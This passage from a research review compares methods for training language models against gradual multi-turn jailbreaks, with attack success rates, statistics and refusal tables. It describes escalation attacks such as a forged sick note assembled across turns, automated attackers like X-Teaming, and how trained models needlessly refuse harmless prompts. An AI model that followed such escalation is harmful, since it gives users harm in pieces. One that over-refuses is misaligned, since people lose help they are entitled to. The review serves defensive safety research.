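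The experiment with forced decisions supports the idea that the decision controls the answer. Ma and colleagues found that forcing "refuse" made every reply safe, even before training. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones, so training had changed the answers as well as the decisions.

Both rewards produced much safer models than the same instructions without training, but needless refusals on XSTest rose from 10% for the original Llama model to about 20%. These results show that a last-turn reward can be enough for scripted attacks, though they don't rule out a benefit from training on earlier turns, because the judges score only the last reply. If a model handled the blank form more carefully at turn three, the script would still continue and the score would not change.

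### Do the two results conflict?

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Ma and colleagues found that spreading a reward evenly over all turns makes a model less safe. He and colleagues also object to equal credit, and instead they pick out particular turns and write a suitable reply for each. A preference pair at turn three shows which of two replies is better at that turn. An equal share of the final reward reflects only whether the conversation ended well or badly, so the failure of equal credit is weak evidence against training on well-chosen turns.

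The two papers disagree about whether earlier turns are worth training on at all. He and colleagues' own results are closer to Ma and colleagues' position, because training on direct-harm pairs alone brought the attack success rate within a point of the best result. But the papers use different methods, data and tests, and neither measures what a user can assemble from several harmless-looking replies.

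A direct test would train the same model in four ways: on last turns only, with equal credit, with extra pairs at latent-risk turns, and with the same number of extra pairs at randomly chosen earlier turns. Comparing the last two would show whether the choice of turns matters or more data is enough. The test would need users who adapt, a judge who considers everything the user has received, and harmless conversations with the same opening turns as the harmful ones. Until someone runs it, the last turn is the safer place to start, since the evidence for it is much stronger and labeling it requires little hindsight.

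### What to do short of refusing

The threshold example assumed that the model must either help or refuse. The answer changes if the model can also ask what the form is for. Suppose that asking is a fifth as bad for an honest user as a refusal and prevents half of the harm. If a missed harm is twice as bad as a needless refusal, asking is the best choice when the chance of a harmful goal is between about 17% and 44%, so the model would ask at turn three and refuse at turn four. If a missed harm is ten times as bad, the range is about 4% to 14%, so the model would ask at turn two and refuse at turn three.

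These numbers are invented, and the assumption about preventing half of the harm is the weakest, because a forger can lie when asked. Even then, the question has some value because the model can compare the user's later requests with the answer. For example, a user who said the form was for a staff handbook has no obvious reason to ask for last week's dates.

The model can also give the useful part of an answer and leave out the rest. A list of what a sick note normally contains serves most curious people, and a form with "sample" printed across it serves the office manager. The rewrites by He and colleagues for latent-risk turns take a similar approach. TurnGate can currently only pass or block, but Shen and colleagues mention clarifying questions, safe alternatives and removing particular details as possible extensions.

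Other systems let the model write the reply and use a separate check to make it more cautious. Guo and colleagues trained a monitor that reads each user message and can send the model feedback before it replies. By default the monitor sends nothing. The training reward depends partly on whether the user's goal was harmful, but the monitor never sees that label and has to judge from the conversation alone. *THRD* describes a system that assesses some replies after the user has received them and uses the result at the next turn. The user would still get the blank form, but the system would look more closely at the request for wording about a strained back. Checking after the reply suits latent-risk turns, where one reply does little damage, but it is too late if the reply completes the harm.

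Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) included the middle course in the training signal. Their method, TRACE, shares its name with two unrelated methods, one by He and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues. Before each reply, their model lists any signs of manipulation, compares an innocent and a harmful reading of the conversation, and assigns a risk score from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 lead to a normal answer, 3 to a cautious one, and 4 and 5 to a refusal. In training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the target score for each turn from the conversation up to that point. These target scores are closer to a judgement of the evidence at the time than labels based on how the conversation ended.

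During reinforcement learning, each turn's reward depends on the correct action for that turn. At a latent-risk turn, where the correct action is caution, a harmless reply that stays on the subject earns a positive reward, scaled down if the reply is too short. A reply with borderline content gets −0.5. A flat refusal is needless at such a turn and gets −1, the same as a harmful reply. Because each turn has its own target, this is quite different from dividing one final reward equally among the turns.

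Across seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, while the share of harmless test prompts that the model answered in full stayed at about 93%. During attacks, the model answered normally at 97% of first turns and refused at 76% of seventh turns. The main results do not separate the effect of the cautious option from the rest of the method. The harmless test prompts were single messages, so they can't test how the model would treat an office manager whose first four turns are the same as a forger's.

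## How the trained models fared against gradual escalation

Nearly every method for training on conversations reduced successful attacks in its developers' own tests. The results are hard to compare, because an attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model.

### How to read a result

Suppose an attack works 10% of the time, and a tester tries it ten times on each goal and counts it as successful if any try works. As with repeated turns, the result depends on whether the failures are independent. The attack success rate is about 65% if they are, but stays at 10% if the attack works on the same 10% of goals every time. Testers therefore have to run all ten tries, because they can't calculate the ten-try rate from the one-try rate alone.

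Conversations raise the same issue, because five turns give a user several chances to ask. Li and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that varying a single-turn attack recovers much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks. A fair comparison would allow both kinds of attack the same number of requests.

Tests also differ in how much of the conversation is fixed. For SafeDialBench, Cao and colleagues had people talk with GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM and adapt each message to the last reply. The finished dialogues serve as fixed histories for testing other models, so a model has to continue from replies it didn't write and might never have given. This is even more rigid than a static replay, in which the model writes its own replies.

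A test may use new goals, new attack methods, or both. A model that resists a familiar attack with new goals has learned more than a list of forbidden topics, but it may have learned to recognize the style of that attack. The results for SafeMTData and XGuard-Train suggest that such recognition is common, since each dataset protected best against the attack from its own developers.

Lu and colleagues tested their models with Crescendo, an automated attack. It succeeded against Llama-3-8B 8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 14% after DPO. All the reported percentages are even, which suggests 50 conversations per model, so these rates probably represent four and seven successful attacks. A difference that small could be due to chance.

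*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) introduces CS-RLHF, a method that trains on single replies and applies a fixed penalty when the average estimated harm exceeds a limit. The paper compares it with Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that keeps adjusting the penalty during training. On 200 single-message attacks, the CS-RLHF model gave 17 unsafe replies and the Safe-RLHF model gave 86. The test of gradual escalation used only five conversations per model, and the CS-RLHF model failed two while the Safe-RLHF model failed three.

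Pandit and colleagues describe the five-conversation result both as broadly similar performance and as a "consistent edge" for their method, CS-RLHF. The data support only the first description. If both models had a true failure rate of 50%, CS-RLHF would still come out ahead in about 38% of such tests. For two failures in five conversations, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 12% to 77%.

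A tester needs roughly 700 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between attack success rates of 10% and 15%. This assumes the conversations are independent. Conversations about the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them provide less information than ten about different goals.

### One comparison on the same conversations

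Ma and colleagues trained all the methods they compared on the same data, so differences in training data don't confound the comparison. The harmful half of the data came from applying five families of automated attacks to goals from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests.

They then tested every model on 3,738 new conversations. Of these, 516 use AdvBench goals kept out of training, and 785 use goals from a separate list, HarmBench. Both sets use the same five attack families as the training data. The other three sets contain unfamiliar attacks: MultiBreak (500 conversations), CoSafe (1,400) and MHJ (537), whose attacks human testers wrote. GPT-5-mini, which was not used in training, judged the final reply using the whole conversation and the goal.

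Among the competing methods, SFT trains the model to imitate refusals and helpful answers that the untrained model wrote. MUSE-D is the defensive half of MUSE, and SDGO uses reinforcement learning to reward a model according to its own judgments of what is harmful. The last two rows of the table show Ma and colleagues' models, one for each of their rewards.

The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended with a safe reply, both averaged over the five test sets and for the human-written attacks alone. The ± figures are 95% intervals for the trained models' averages. For the human-written attacks, the intervals are about ±4 points.

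| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, human attacks | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 38.0 | 46.1 | 22.3 |
| SFT | 75.9 ±1.4 | 55.1 | 59.9 ±1.7 | 35.6 |
| DPO | 69.4 ±1.5 | 46.7 | 80.2 ±1.4 | 53.6 |
| SDGO | 60.6 ±1.7 | 39.1 | 47.9 ±1.7 | 33.0 |
| MTSA | 69.2 ±1.5 | 47.1 | 84.8 ±1.3 | 70.9 |
| MUSE-D | 67.2 ±1.6 | 45.3 | 85.7 ±1.2 | 61.5 |
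| X-Boundary | 86.3 ±1.2 | 52.0 | 64.6 ±1.5 | 27.4 |
| Last-turn reinforcement learning, rule | 90.4 ±1.0 | 58.5 | 93.4 ±0.9 | 75.2 |
| Last-turn reinforcement learning, judge | 92.9 ±0.9 | 71.1 | 87.6 ±1.1 | 63.1 |

The intervals for the averages account for conversations that share a goal, but not for random variation between training runs. A second run of the same method might score a few points higher or lower.

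Last-turn reinforcement learning has the highest averages on both models, but its lead varies. On Qwen, the model trained with the rule is 7.7 points ahead of MUSE-D, while the one trained with the judge is only 1.9 points ahead. Ma and colleagues consider the judge version and the best competitor comparable there. On the three sets with unfamiliar attacks, the judge version and MTSA both average 84.8%.

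The better reward also depends on the model. Training with the judge's reward produced the safer Llama, while training with the rule's reward produced the safer Qwen. Ma and colleagues do not settle on a reason, but they note that the rewards differ in more than one way and that Qwen, unlike Llama, does some reasoning of its own before it writes the decision.

### The decision line helps even without training

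The comparison holds the data constant but not the reply format, because only Ma and colleagues' own models assess the user's intent and write a decision before they answer. On Qwen, instructions to do this raised the average safe rate from 46.1% to between 71% and 72% without any training, which is more than half of the rule version's total gain. On Llama, the rule version's instructions raised the average from 59.9% to 66.3%, while the judge version's instructions, which also allow a safe redirection, barely changed it.

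The competing methods did not use replies that begin with a decision line. DPO might do much better with one, given how much less safe Ma and colleagues' own model was when trained without it. The table is therefore good evidence for their method as a whole, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning beats preference pairs.

### What MTSA's reward added to DPO

MTSA's reward for how the conversation ends made no difference on Llama, although such a reward should be one of the likelier ways to help against gradual escalation. MTSA scored 69.2% and plain DPO scored 69.4%. On Qwen, MTSA was 4.6 points safer than plain DPO. About three quarters of that gain came from the human-written attacks, where MTSA scored 70.9% and DPO scored 53.6%.

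The Qwen model trained with MTSA also refused more of the harmless requests in XSTest than the one trained with DPO (38.4% compared with 26.0%). Some of its safety advantage may therefore come from refusing more readily in general.

Ma and colleagues tested MTSA's way of scoring replies, but they trained on fixed attack conversations, without the learning attacker that was supposed to make the training hard. Their experiment therefore did not test the full procedure, for which the MTSA paper reported large gains in its own experiments.

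### The competing methods needed retuning

With their published settings, DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary all left Qwen about as unsafe as before training, so Ma and colleagues had to change each of them.

DPO training used a higher learning rate, $10^{-4}$, and eight passes through the data. For MUSE-D, a dataset in which 89% of the preferred replies were refusals replaced a mixed one in which only 32% were. X-Boundary needed a set of harmless conversations close to the harmful ones, and a correction for the scale of Qwen's internal activations, which are about 18 times as large as Llama's. Without the correction, the part of the loss that preserves harmless behaviour outweighed the part that removes harmful behaviour.

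The problem with MTSA was that its training target was too small. Ma and colleagues at first rescaled the difference in rewards, so training aimed for a gap of only about 1 between the log-probabilities of the two replies, which the model reached without changing its behaviour. With the original scale, the target was about 350, roughly the gap that DPO reached on the same pairs.

These changes also matter for the Llama results, where the competitors kept their published settings. DPO, MTSA and MUSE-D improved the average safe rate by 7 to 10 points on Llama, compared with 34 to 40 points on Qwen. Ma and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for their own models on both. The competitors may have had too little training on Llama, in which case stronger settings would narrow the gap. SDGO, which Ma and colleagues don't list among the methods they adjusted, hardly improved either model.

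The competing methods also rank differently on the two models. SFT beat DPO by 6.5 points on Llama but lost to it by 20 on Qwen. X-Boundary was the best competitor on Llama but trailed DPO, MTSA and MUSE-D by more than 15 points on Qwen. A developer with a third model could not use this table to predict which of these competing methods would work best on it.

### Human-written attacks remained the hardest

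Every model in the table did worst against the human-written attacks, except the Qwen model trained with SDGO, which did worse on MultiBreak. Results were much better against automated attacks. The rule-trained Qwen gave a safe final reply in at least 97% of conversations on each of the other four sets, but in only 75.2% of those with human-written attacks.

On Llama, the rule version's advantage over SFT nearly disappears under gradual escalation. It was safe in 58.5% of these conversations and SFT in 55.1%, a difference of about one standard error, although their overall averages are 14.5 points apart. The judge version reached 71.1%, clearly better than either. On Qwen, the rule version leads MTSA by 4.3 points with a standard error of about 2.7, and Ma and colleagues accept that the test doesn't show a clear difference between the two.

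This is probably because people vary their approach more than five automated attacks do. A high average over mostly automated tests may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model would resist a determined person.

The rule-trained Qwen's strong results mostly held under five other judges. It came first or second in all 25 comparisons across five test sets. Its average lead over the best competitor was 7.1 points on MultiBreak, but only 2.6 on the human-written attacks.

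The Llama results depend more on the judge. GPT-5-mini rated X-Boundary safe in 97.9% of the AdvBench conversations, while Qwen3Guard gave it 36.8%, well below the 65.3% for the untrained model. On AdvBench, four of the five other judges rated the untrained Llama safer than the same model after SFT, DPO, MTSA or MUSE-D, while GPT-5-mini rated it less safe than all four. This disagreement appears only on AdvBench, so the untrained model's scores may contain an error.

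### The cost in needless refusals

Ma and colleagues measured over-refusal with 250 prompts from XSTest and 340 from XSB. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each model refused and its MT-Bench score out of 10.

| Training | Llama: XSTest | Llama: XSB | Llama: MT-Bench | Qwen: XSTest | Qwen: XSB | Qwen: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 30.0 | 6.20 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 6.08 |
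| SFT | 14.0 | 45.6 | 5.67 | 17.6 | 40.9 | 7.53 |
| DPO | 10.4 | 34.4 | 6.26 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 5.87 |
| SDGO | 11.6 | 30.9 | 6.11 | 10.0 | 15.9 | 6.23 |
| MTSA | 10.8 | 36.5 | 6.12 | 38.4 | 53.5 | 5.99 |
| MUSE-D | 8.4 | 33.2 | 6.27 | 20.4 | 40.9 | 5.87 |
| X-Boundary | 16.8 | 50.3 | 6.26 | 18.8 | 49.1 | 5.69 |
| Last-turn, rule | 20.4 | 54.4 | 5.86 | 26.4 | 56.8 | 7.36 |
| Last-turn, judge | 21.6 | 50.0 | 5.21 | 16.8 | 42.6 | 6.96 |

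With the rule, needless refusals on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the increases are well outside the margin of error, but they call the loss of helpfulness modest. That is hard to reconcile with the results on XSB, where both rule-trained models refused more than half of the harmless prompts. For Qwen, part of the increase came from the instructions alone, which raised refusals to 14.8% on XSTest and 37.9% on XSB before any training.

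Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose a system receives ten harmless but dangerous-sounding requests for every attempt at gradual escalation. Over 100 attempts, the rule-trained Llama would prevent about 30 harmful endings that the untrained model would allow. It would also refuse 104 to 244 more of the 1,000 harmless requests, depending on whether they resemble XSTest or XSB. That is about three to eight needless refusals for each harmful ending prevented, which is worthwhile if the harm is as serious as a weapon but not if it is as minor as a forged sick note.

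Comparisons are fairer between methods that refuse about equally often. On Llama, the judge version and X-Boundary both refused about half of XSB, and the judge version was 6.6 points safer. On Qwen, the rule version was 8.6 points safer than MTSA, while refusing about as often on XSB and less often on XSTest. So greater caution does not explain all of the advantage of last-turn reinforcement learning. But on Qwen, the judge version was only 1.9 points safer than MUSE-D, which refused about as often.

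A model that refuses more prompts is not necessarily safer. Lu and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which trains a model to make harmful text less likely without showing it a better answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting model refused 58% to 85% of the harmless prompts in four tests, yet ActorAttack still succeeded 38% of the time. The attack succeeded just as often against the model trained with DPO, which refused only 12% to 32% of those prompts.

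X-Boundary's main attraction is that it causes few needless refusals, but Ma and colleagues only partly reproduced this. Lu and colleagues found that it raised refusals on XSTest by less than two points on Llama-3-8B. Ma and colleagues found increases of nearly seven points on Llama-3.1-8B and almost twelve on Qwen3-8B. The two studies used different models and training data, and either could explain the difference.

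Changes in conversation quality were mixed. The judge version lowered Llama's MT-Bench score from 6.20 to 5.21, more than chance would explain, while the rule version's drop to 5.86 is within the margin of error. Qwen's score rose from 6.08 to 7.36 with the rule version, but the instructions alone raised it to 7.33. Scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following barely changed for any method. However, Ma and colleagues ran those tests without the usual chat format, so the tests would probably miss most changes in how the model behaves as an assistant.

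None of these tests shows how the models would treat the office manager. XSTest contains only single messages, and MT-Bench's conversations are too short and ordinary to resemble an attack. Ma and colleagues trained on long harmless conversations, which should help, but they don't report how often the trained models refused in such conversations.

### What fixed scripts leave out

Ma and colleagues tested only scripted attacks, and they list the lack of tests with users who adapt as an open limitation. The human-written attacks didn't adapt to the trained models either, because the people who wrote them were responding to other models.

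A script can make a cautious model look safer than it is. If the model refuses to provide the blank sick note, later scripted requests that refer to the note no longer make sense and are easy to answer safely, whereas a real forger would have changed tactics. A script can also make a model look less safe than it is, because it continues after a refusal that would have made many real users give up.

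Real users can also start again. The rule-trained Qwen faced each human-written attack once and failed on 24.8% of them. If repeated attempts were independent, a user who tried three times would succeed at least once about 57% of the time.

Ma and colleagues tested repeated attempts at direct requests by sampling twelve responses to each of 104 requests at various randomness settings. Their trained models almost never switched from refusing to complying. But even the untrained models usually refused these requests, so the test provides little evidence about conversations that escalate gradually.

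An adaptive attacker succeeded more than twice as often against Rahman and colleagues' XGuard-Train model when given more plans and longer conversations. Ma and colleagues' models might resist such an attacker better, but a static replay can't show whether they do.

### What the large developers disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say more about how their models perform than about how they train them for long conversations, and none of the statements below describes a method for conversation-level training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction, reinforcement learning and human-preference data among the data used in post-training, but does not specify whether any of it scores whole conversations.

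Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, although it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Results on one kind of test can therefore change without a matching change on the other. Anthropic updated part of its multi-turn testing for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with changes in how attackers behave, which makes the tests more realistic but scores harder to compare across models.

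GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests with cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to "new training techniques for model robustness." In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones, including in severe cases where the danger lies in the context and not in an explicit request. That would be a better tradeoff than any of the last-turn models achieved in Ma and colleagues' tests, but OpenAI does not name the techniques, so outsiders cannot tell whether training on whole conversations contributed.

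## Whether training on single replies can do the same job

If a model could learn to resist gradual escalation from single requests, developers would not need simulated users or judges that read whole conversations.

Training on single replies might be enough because a harmful reply looks much the same however the user got there. No dataset will contain every way a user can lead up to a forged sick note, but if training makes the forgery unlikely after one blunt request, it may also become unlikely at the end of a long conversation. Li and colleagues build their TRACE method on this idea. They prove that a low loss on single replies does not by itself guarantee safety in long conversations, then work out what other conditions are needed.

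### When suppression carries over

A language model writes one token at a time. At any point in a reply, let $Q$ be the total probability the model assigns to next tokens that would be unsafe there. $Q_{\text{old}}$ is its value before training, and $Q_{\text{new}}$ is its value after. The theorem uses five quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Budget $B$ | The expected sum of $Q_{\text{old}}$ over all risky points in the new model's conversations |
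| Coverage $\rho$ | The share of $B$ at points that have a match in the training data, meaning a point in a rejected reply to a request with the same harmful aim |
| Suppression $\Delta$ | Training divided the unsafe probability at each match by at least $e^{\Delta}$ |
| Slack $\varepsilon$ | Moving between a point in a conversation and its match can raise the unsafe probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ |
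| Leakage $L$ | The total increase in unsafe probability at points that are not covered |

Take a point $c$ in a conversation and its match $m$ in the training data. Then

$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q_{\text{new}}(m) \le e^{\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{old}}(m) \le e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{old}}(c).$$

The first step goes from the conversation to the training example, the second uses the suppression achieved there, and the third goes back to the conversation. Slack therefore counts twice. Points without a match keep their old risk, plus any leakage. Adding everything up limits the trajectory risk, the expected number of unsafe replies:

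$$\mathcal{R}_T(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le \big[1 - \rho\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta})\big]\,B + L.$$

Suppose the budget is 0.8, coverage is 90% and leakage is 0.02. Suppose also that training has made unsafe tokens 20 times less likely at the matches ($\Delta \approx 3$), and that the slack is a factor of about 1.65 ($\varepsilon = 0.5$). The unsafe probability at covered points is then at most $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of its old value. The bound is about 0.20, so harmful help occurs in at most a fifth of conversations.

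If the slack is instead a factor of 7.4 ($\varepsilon = 2$) and everything else stays the same, the exponent becomes $4 - 3 = 1$, so unsafe tokens at covered points could be 2.7 times as likely as before training. The bound rises to about 2.06 unsafe replies per conversation, which places no useful limit on the attack success rate. Training may still have worked, but the theorem no longer rules out failure. Without leakage, the bound falls below the budget only if some risk is covered and $\Delta$ is greater than $2\varepsilon$.

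Incomplete coverage is a separate limit, since even perfect suppression at 30% coverage leaves 70% of the budget. A looser matching standard raises coverage, but it also increases the slack, because the matched points have less in common.

### What the bound leaves open

The budget measures how the old model would behave in the new model's conversations, so it can be quite different from the old model's actual risk. The old model might complete the forgery at once, and the user leaves. The new model refuses, so the user tries four more approaches, and the old model would have had some chance of failing at each of them. If the old model's own trajectory risk is 0.9 and the budget is 2, training that halves the budget still allows a risk of 1.0, so the new model could be less safe than the old one without violating the bound.

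Li and colleagues point out this limit. They did not estimate coverage, slack or leakage for any model, so the theorem explains how single-reply training could work but doesn't predict how well it will work.

The theorem also has nothing to say about latent-risk turns, because trajectory risk counts only unsafe replies.

### Passing credit back within one reply

TRACE stands for "trajectory return attribution and contrastive erasure", but each trajectory is a single reply. Each training example has a harmful request, a safe reply and a harmful reply, and the method treats the two replies differently.

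In the safe reply, the method gives more weight to tokens that lead to a refusal. To find them, it compares the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a public copy, $\pi_{\text{abl}}$, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. The immediate credit for token $y_j$, given the request and the tokens before it, is

$$r_j = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j) - \log \pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j).$$

In a reply that begins "I cannot help", the word "cannot" gets a lot of credit and "I" gets little, since a harmful reply can start with "I" too. But the first words largely determine where a reply goes. The method therefore passes credit backward:

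$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

If the three words have immediate credits of 0.4, 2.0 and 0.6, their totals are 1.55, 2.3 and 0.6, so the credit for "I" nearly quadruples. The method turns these totals into weights within a fixed range, and training raises the probability of the most heavily weighted tokens the most.

In the harmful reply, the method picks up to ten positions where the token's probability has risen most, or fallen least, relative to the original model. At each position, it lowers that token's probability and is meant to lower the probability of likely alternatives too, so that the model can't just rephrase the harmful answer. It may often fail to lower the alternatives. According to Li and colleagues' gradient calculation, with their settings, the loss directly lowers an alternative's score only when the candidate tokens together hold less than half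 of the total probability. The ten most likely tokens usually hold more than half, and the loss then raises the alternatives' scores.

The third part replaces the harmless examples that other methods use to preserve ordinary behaviour. It penalizes the size of the gradient, because smaller gradients mean smaller changes to the model in general. To estimate the penalty's effect, the method computes a second gradient a short distance away. This distance, called the radius, controls the penalty's strength.

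### Results on seven attacks

Li and colleagues trained five models of 1 to 27 billion parameters on 400 single-turn pairs. Half of the safe replies were no longer than 14 words. They then ran seven multi-turn attack protocols, two with fixed user messages and five that adapt to the model. An attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation was harmful. The seven competing methods, including SFT, DPO and X-Boundary, used the same 400 pairs.

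The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the seven protocols except in the last column. The best competitor for each model is the one with the lowest average.

| Model | Before training | Best competitor | Li and colleagues' method | Same method, X-Teaming only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 53.1 | 26.6 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 58.9 | 27.1 | 34.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 49.9 | 27.3 | 76.7 |
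| Qwen-3.5-27B | unclear | 42.8 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 54.7 | 34.4 | 50.9 |
| Average | | 51.9 | 29.0 | 54.0 |

The method had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. Scores on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 1.23 points. But X-Teaming still succeeded more than half the time on average, and more than three quarters of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B.

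Safety training on single replies doesn't carry over to conversations by default. On Llama-3.1-8B, five of the seven competing methods raised the average attack success rate, each by less than two points. On Qwen-3.6-27B, all seven raised it, by 7.5 to 12.3 points.

Some of the published figures look like copying errors. The results for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on all seven attacks, so the table leaves that cell blank. Six of the seven figures for W-DOOR, the best competitor on three models, are also the same on Qwen-3.6-27B as on Llama. If W-DOOR's true average on Qwen-3.6-27B were as low as on Qwen-3.5-27B, the competitors' overall average would be 49.5% instead of 51.9%, so the main result would still hold.

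A second concern is that Li and colleagues chose their settings on Llama-3.1-8B using the same benchmarks they report, which inflates the Llama results. The other models also improved with similar settings, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

When the researchers removed one part of the method at a time on Llama, removing the weighting of the safe reply had the largest effect, raising the average attack success rate from 27.1% to 50.4%. Using only immediate credit, instead of passing credit back, raised it to 43.6%, and removing the treatment of the harmful reply raised it only to 34.9%. These results fit the argument about similar harmful answers less well than the headline result does. The model seems to have gained more from learning how to begin a refusal than from learning which harmful text to avoid, although making a refusal more likely also makes a harmful opening less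 likely.

### The price in refusals

On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. The radius of the gradient penalty changes the balance:

| Radius | Average attack success rate (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31.3 | 12.2 |
| 0.05 (default) | 27.1 | 17.2 |
| 0.1 | 25.6 | 22.9 |
| 0.2 | 23.6 | 47.5 |

The smallest radius is the most attractive, because W-DOOR refused about as often (11.8%) yet had an attack success rate of 59.3%. General caution therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

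But when every training request is harmful, a penalty meant to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour evidently does not keep it willing to help. Li and colleagues measured refusals only on Llama, so the rates for their two largest models are unknown. They trained those models with a radius of 0.2, the setting at which Llama refused almost half of the harmless prompts. The larger models may refuse fewer, because they were trained for fewer steps and only small sets of added weights were changed.

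### The comparison that is missing

None of the competing models was trained on conversations. X-Boundary normally is, but here it was trained on the same single-turn pairs as the others. The experiment therefore shows that one way of training on single replies beats seven others, but not whether training on conversations would have worked better.

Ma and colleagues used the same Llama model and the same 537 human-written attacks, which allows an indirect comparison. Their SFT, DPO and X-Boundary models, trained on conversations, all became safer on these attacks. Training on single replies made the model slightly less safe with SFT and helped only a little with DPO and X-Boundary. Conversation data seems to matter a great deal for these standard methods.

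TRACE is an exception to that pattern. It reduced harmful outcomes on the human-written attacks from 68% to 23%, while Ma and colleagues' best Llama model went from 62% to 29%. Refusals on XSTest rose by about 12 points in both cases. The studies used different judges, and Li and colleagues applied the stricter rule of counting a harmful reply at any turn, but they had also tuned their method on this test. Given these differences, a good single-reply method seems able to roughly match a good conversation-level one on fixed scripts, at least on this model.

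Researchers could settle the question by applying TRACE's loss to 400 single requests and to 400 requests that each follow a conversation. The loss would need no changes, because a request can include the earlier conversation.

Training on conversations also protects against single-message attacks. Yan and colleagues trained only on conversations, and the success rate of one single-message attack on Llama-3-8B fell from 80% to 42.5%. Miah and colleagues likewise found that their conversation-trained model resisted single-message attacks. This suggests that the two kinds of training teach something in common, but protection may transfer more easily from long contexts to short ones than the reverse.

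### Training the structure of reasoning

Another route is to change how a model thinks before it answers. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning first. When asked, these models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but they often helped with the harmful ones anyway. The paper attributes this to training on mathematics and code, which teaches a model to understand a problem and then solve it.

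Their models, called R1-ALT, learn to restate the problem in one sentence, say in another whether the request is harmful, and then either stop or reason as usual. The training data is about 900 harmful and 100 harmless single requests, chosen at random from an existing collection. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on one GPU.

In a multi-turn test, models trained on R1-ALT gave harmful responses in 6 of 40 conversations (15%), compared with 21 (52.5%) for the untrained models. The test covered ten goals and four model sizes, with an attacker that adapted over up to eight turns. The improvement over the untrained models is large, but models trained on STAR-1, a rival dataset of 1,000 examples, failed in 9 conversations, and a difference of three could easily be chance. At the two smaller sizes, STAR-1 models had no failures and R1-ALT models had three.

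In and colleagues say that their model refuses when a conversation begins to shift toward harm, before the user makes the harmful request. It could also refuse the office manager's blank form, but they did not test harmless conversations. On single harmless prompts from XSTest, the four models' refusal rates rose from less than 1% to between 11% and 32%.

With no harmless examples in the training data, the two models tested refused about 84% of harmless prompts. When 500 of the 1,000 examples were harmless, they refused 2% or less but complied with more than 70% of harmful requests. Tripling the dataset worked much better, reducing needless refusals to 2.4% with no loss of safety on single requests. It is unknown whether the larger dataset also protects against gradual escalation.

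### How much of the problem is repeated trying

The case for single-reply training would be stronger if multi-turn attacks worked mostly by giving the attacker more attempts. Yang and colleagues found that varied single-turn attacks recover much of the multi-turn advantage, which is some evidence that they do. If attempts are independent, training on single replies alone that cuts the success rate of one request from 10% to 2% also cuts the rate for five attempts from 41% to about 10%.

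*MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that an attack may look better than its rivals simply because it has a larger search budget. X-Teaming fits this description, since it used about 70 turns per goal in Li and colleagues' tests, compared with six for ActorAttack. If the untrained Llama had a constant 3.5% chance of failing on each turn, 70 turns would be enough to produce X-Teaming's 92% success rate against it.

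*MultiBreak* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. With one attempt each, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single adversarial prompts with the same goals. But the paper grouped its conversations by how many turns a successful attack had needed, and this selection may favour the multi-turn attacks. A conversation also gives the model more chances to fail than a single prompt does.

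In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breaking, a defence trained on single replies. Circuit breaking had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but it reduced the success rate of gradual escalation only from 64.2% to 54.2%.

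Those rates alone do not refute the argument from repeated trying. The attacker had up to ten turns and could go back and try again ten times. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 3.8% chance of success, would succeed at least once 54% of the time. The close match is partly luck, since the goals differed and attempts in one conversation are not independent, but the calculation shows how much repetition could raise the success rate.

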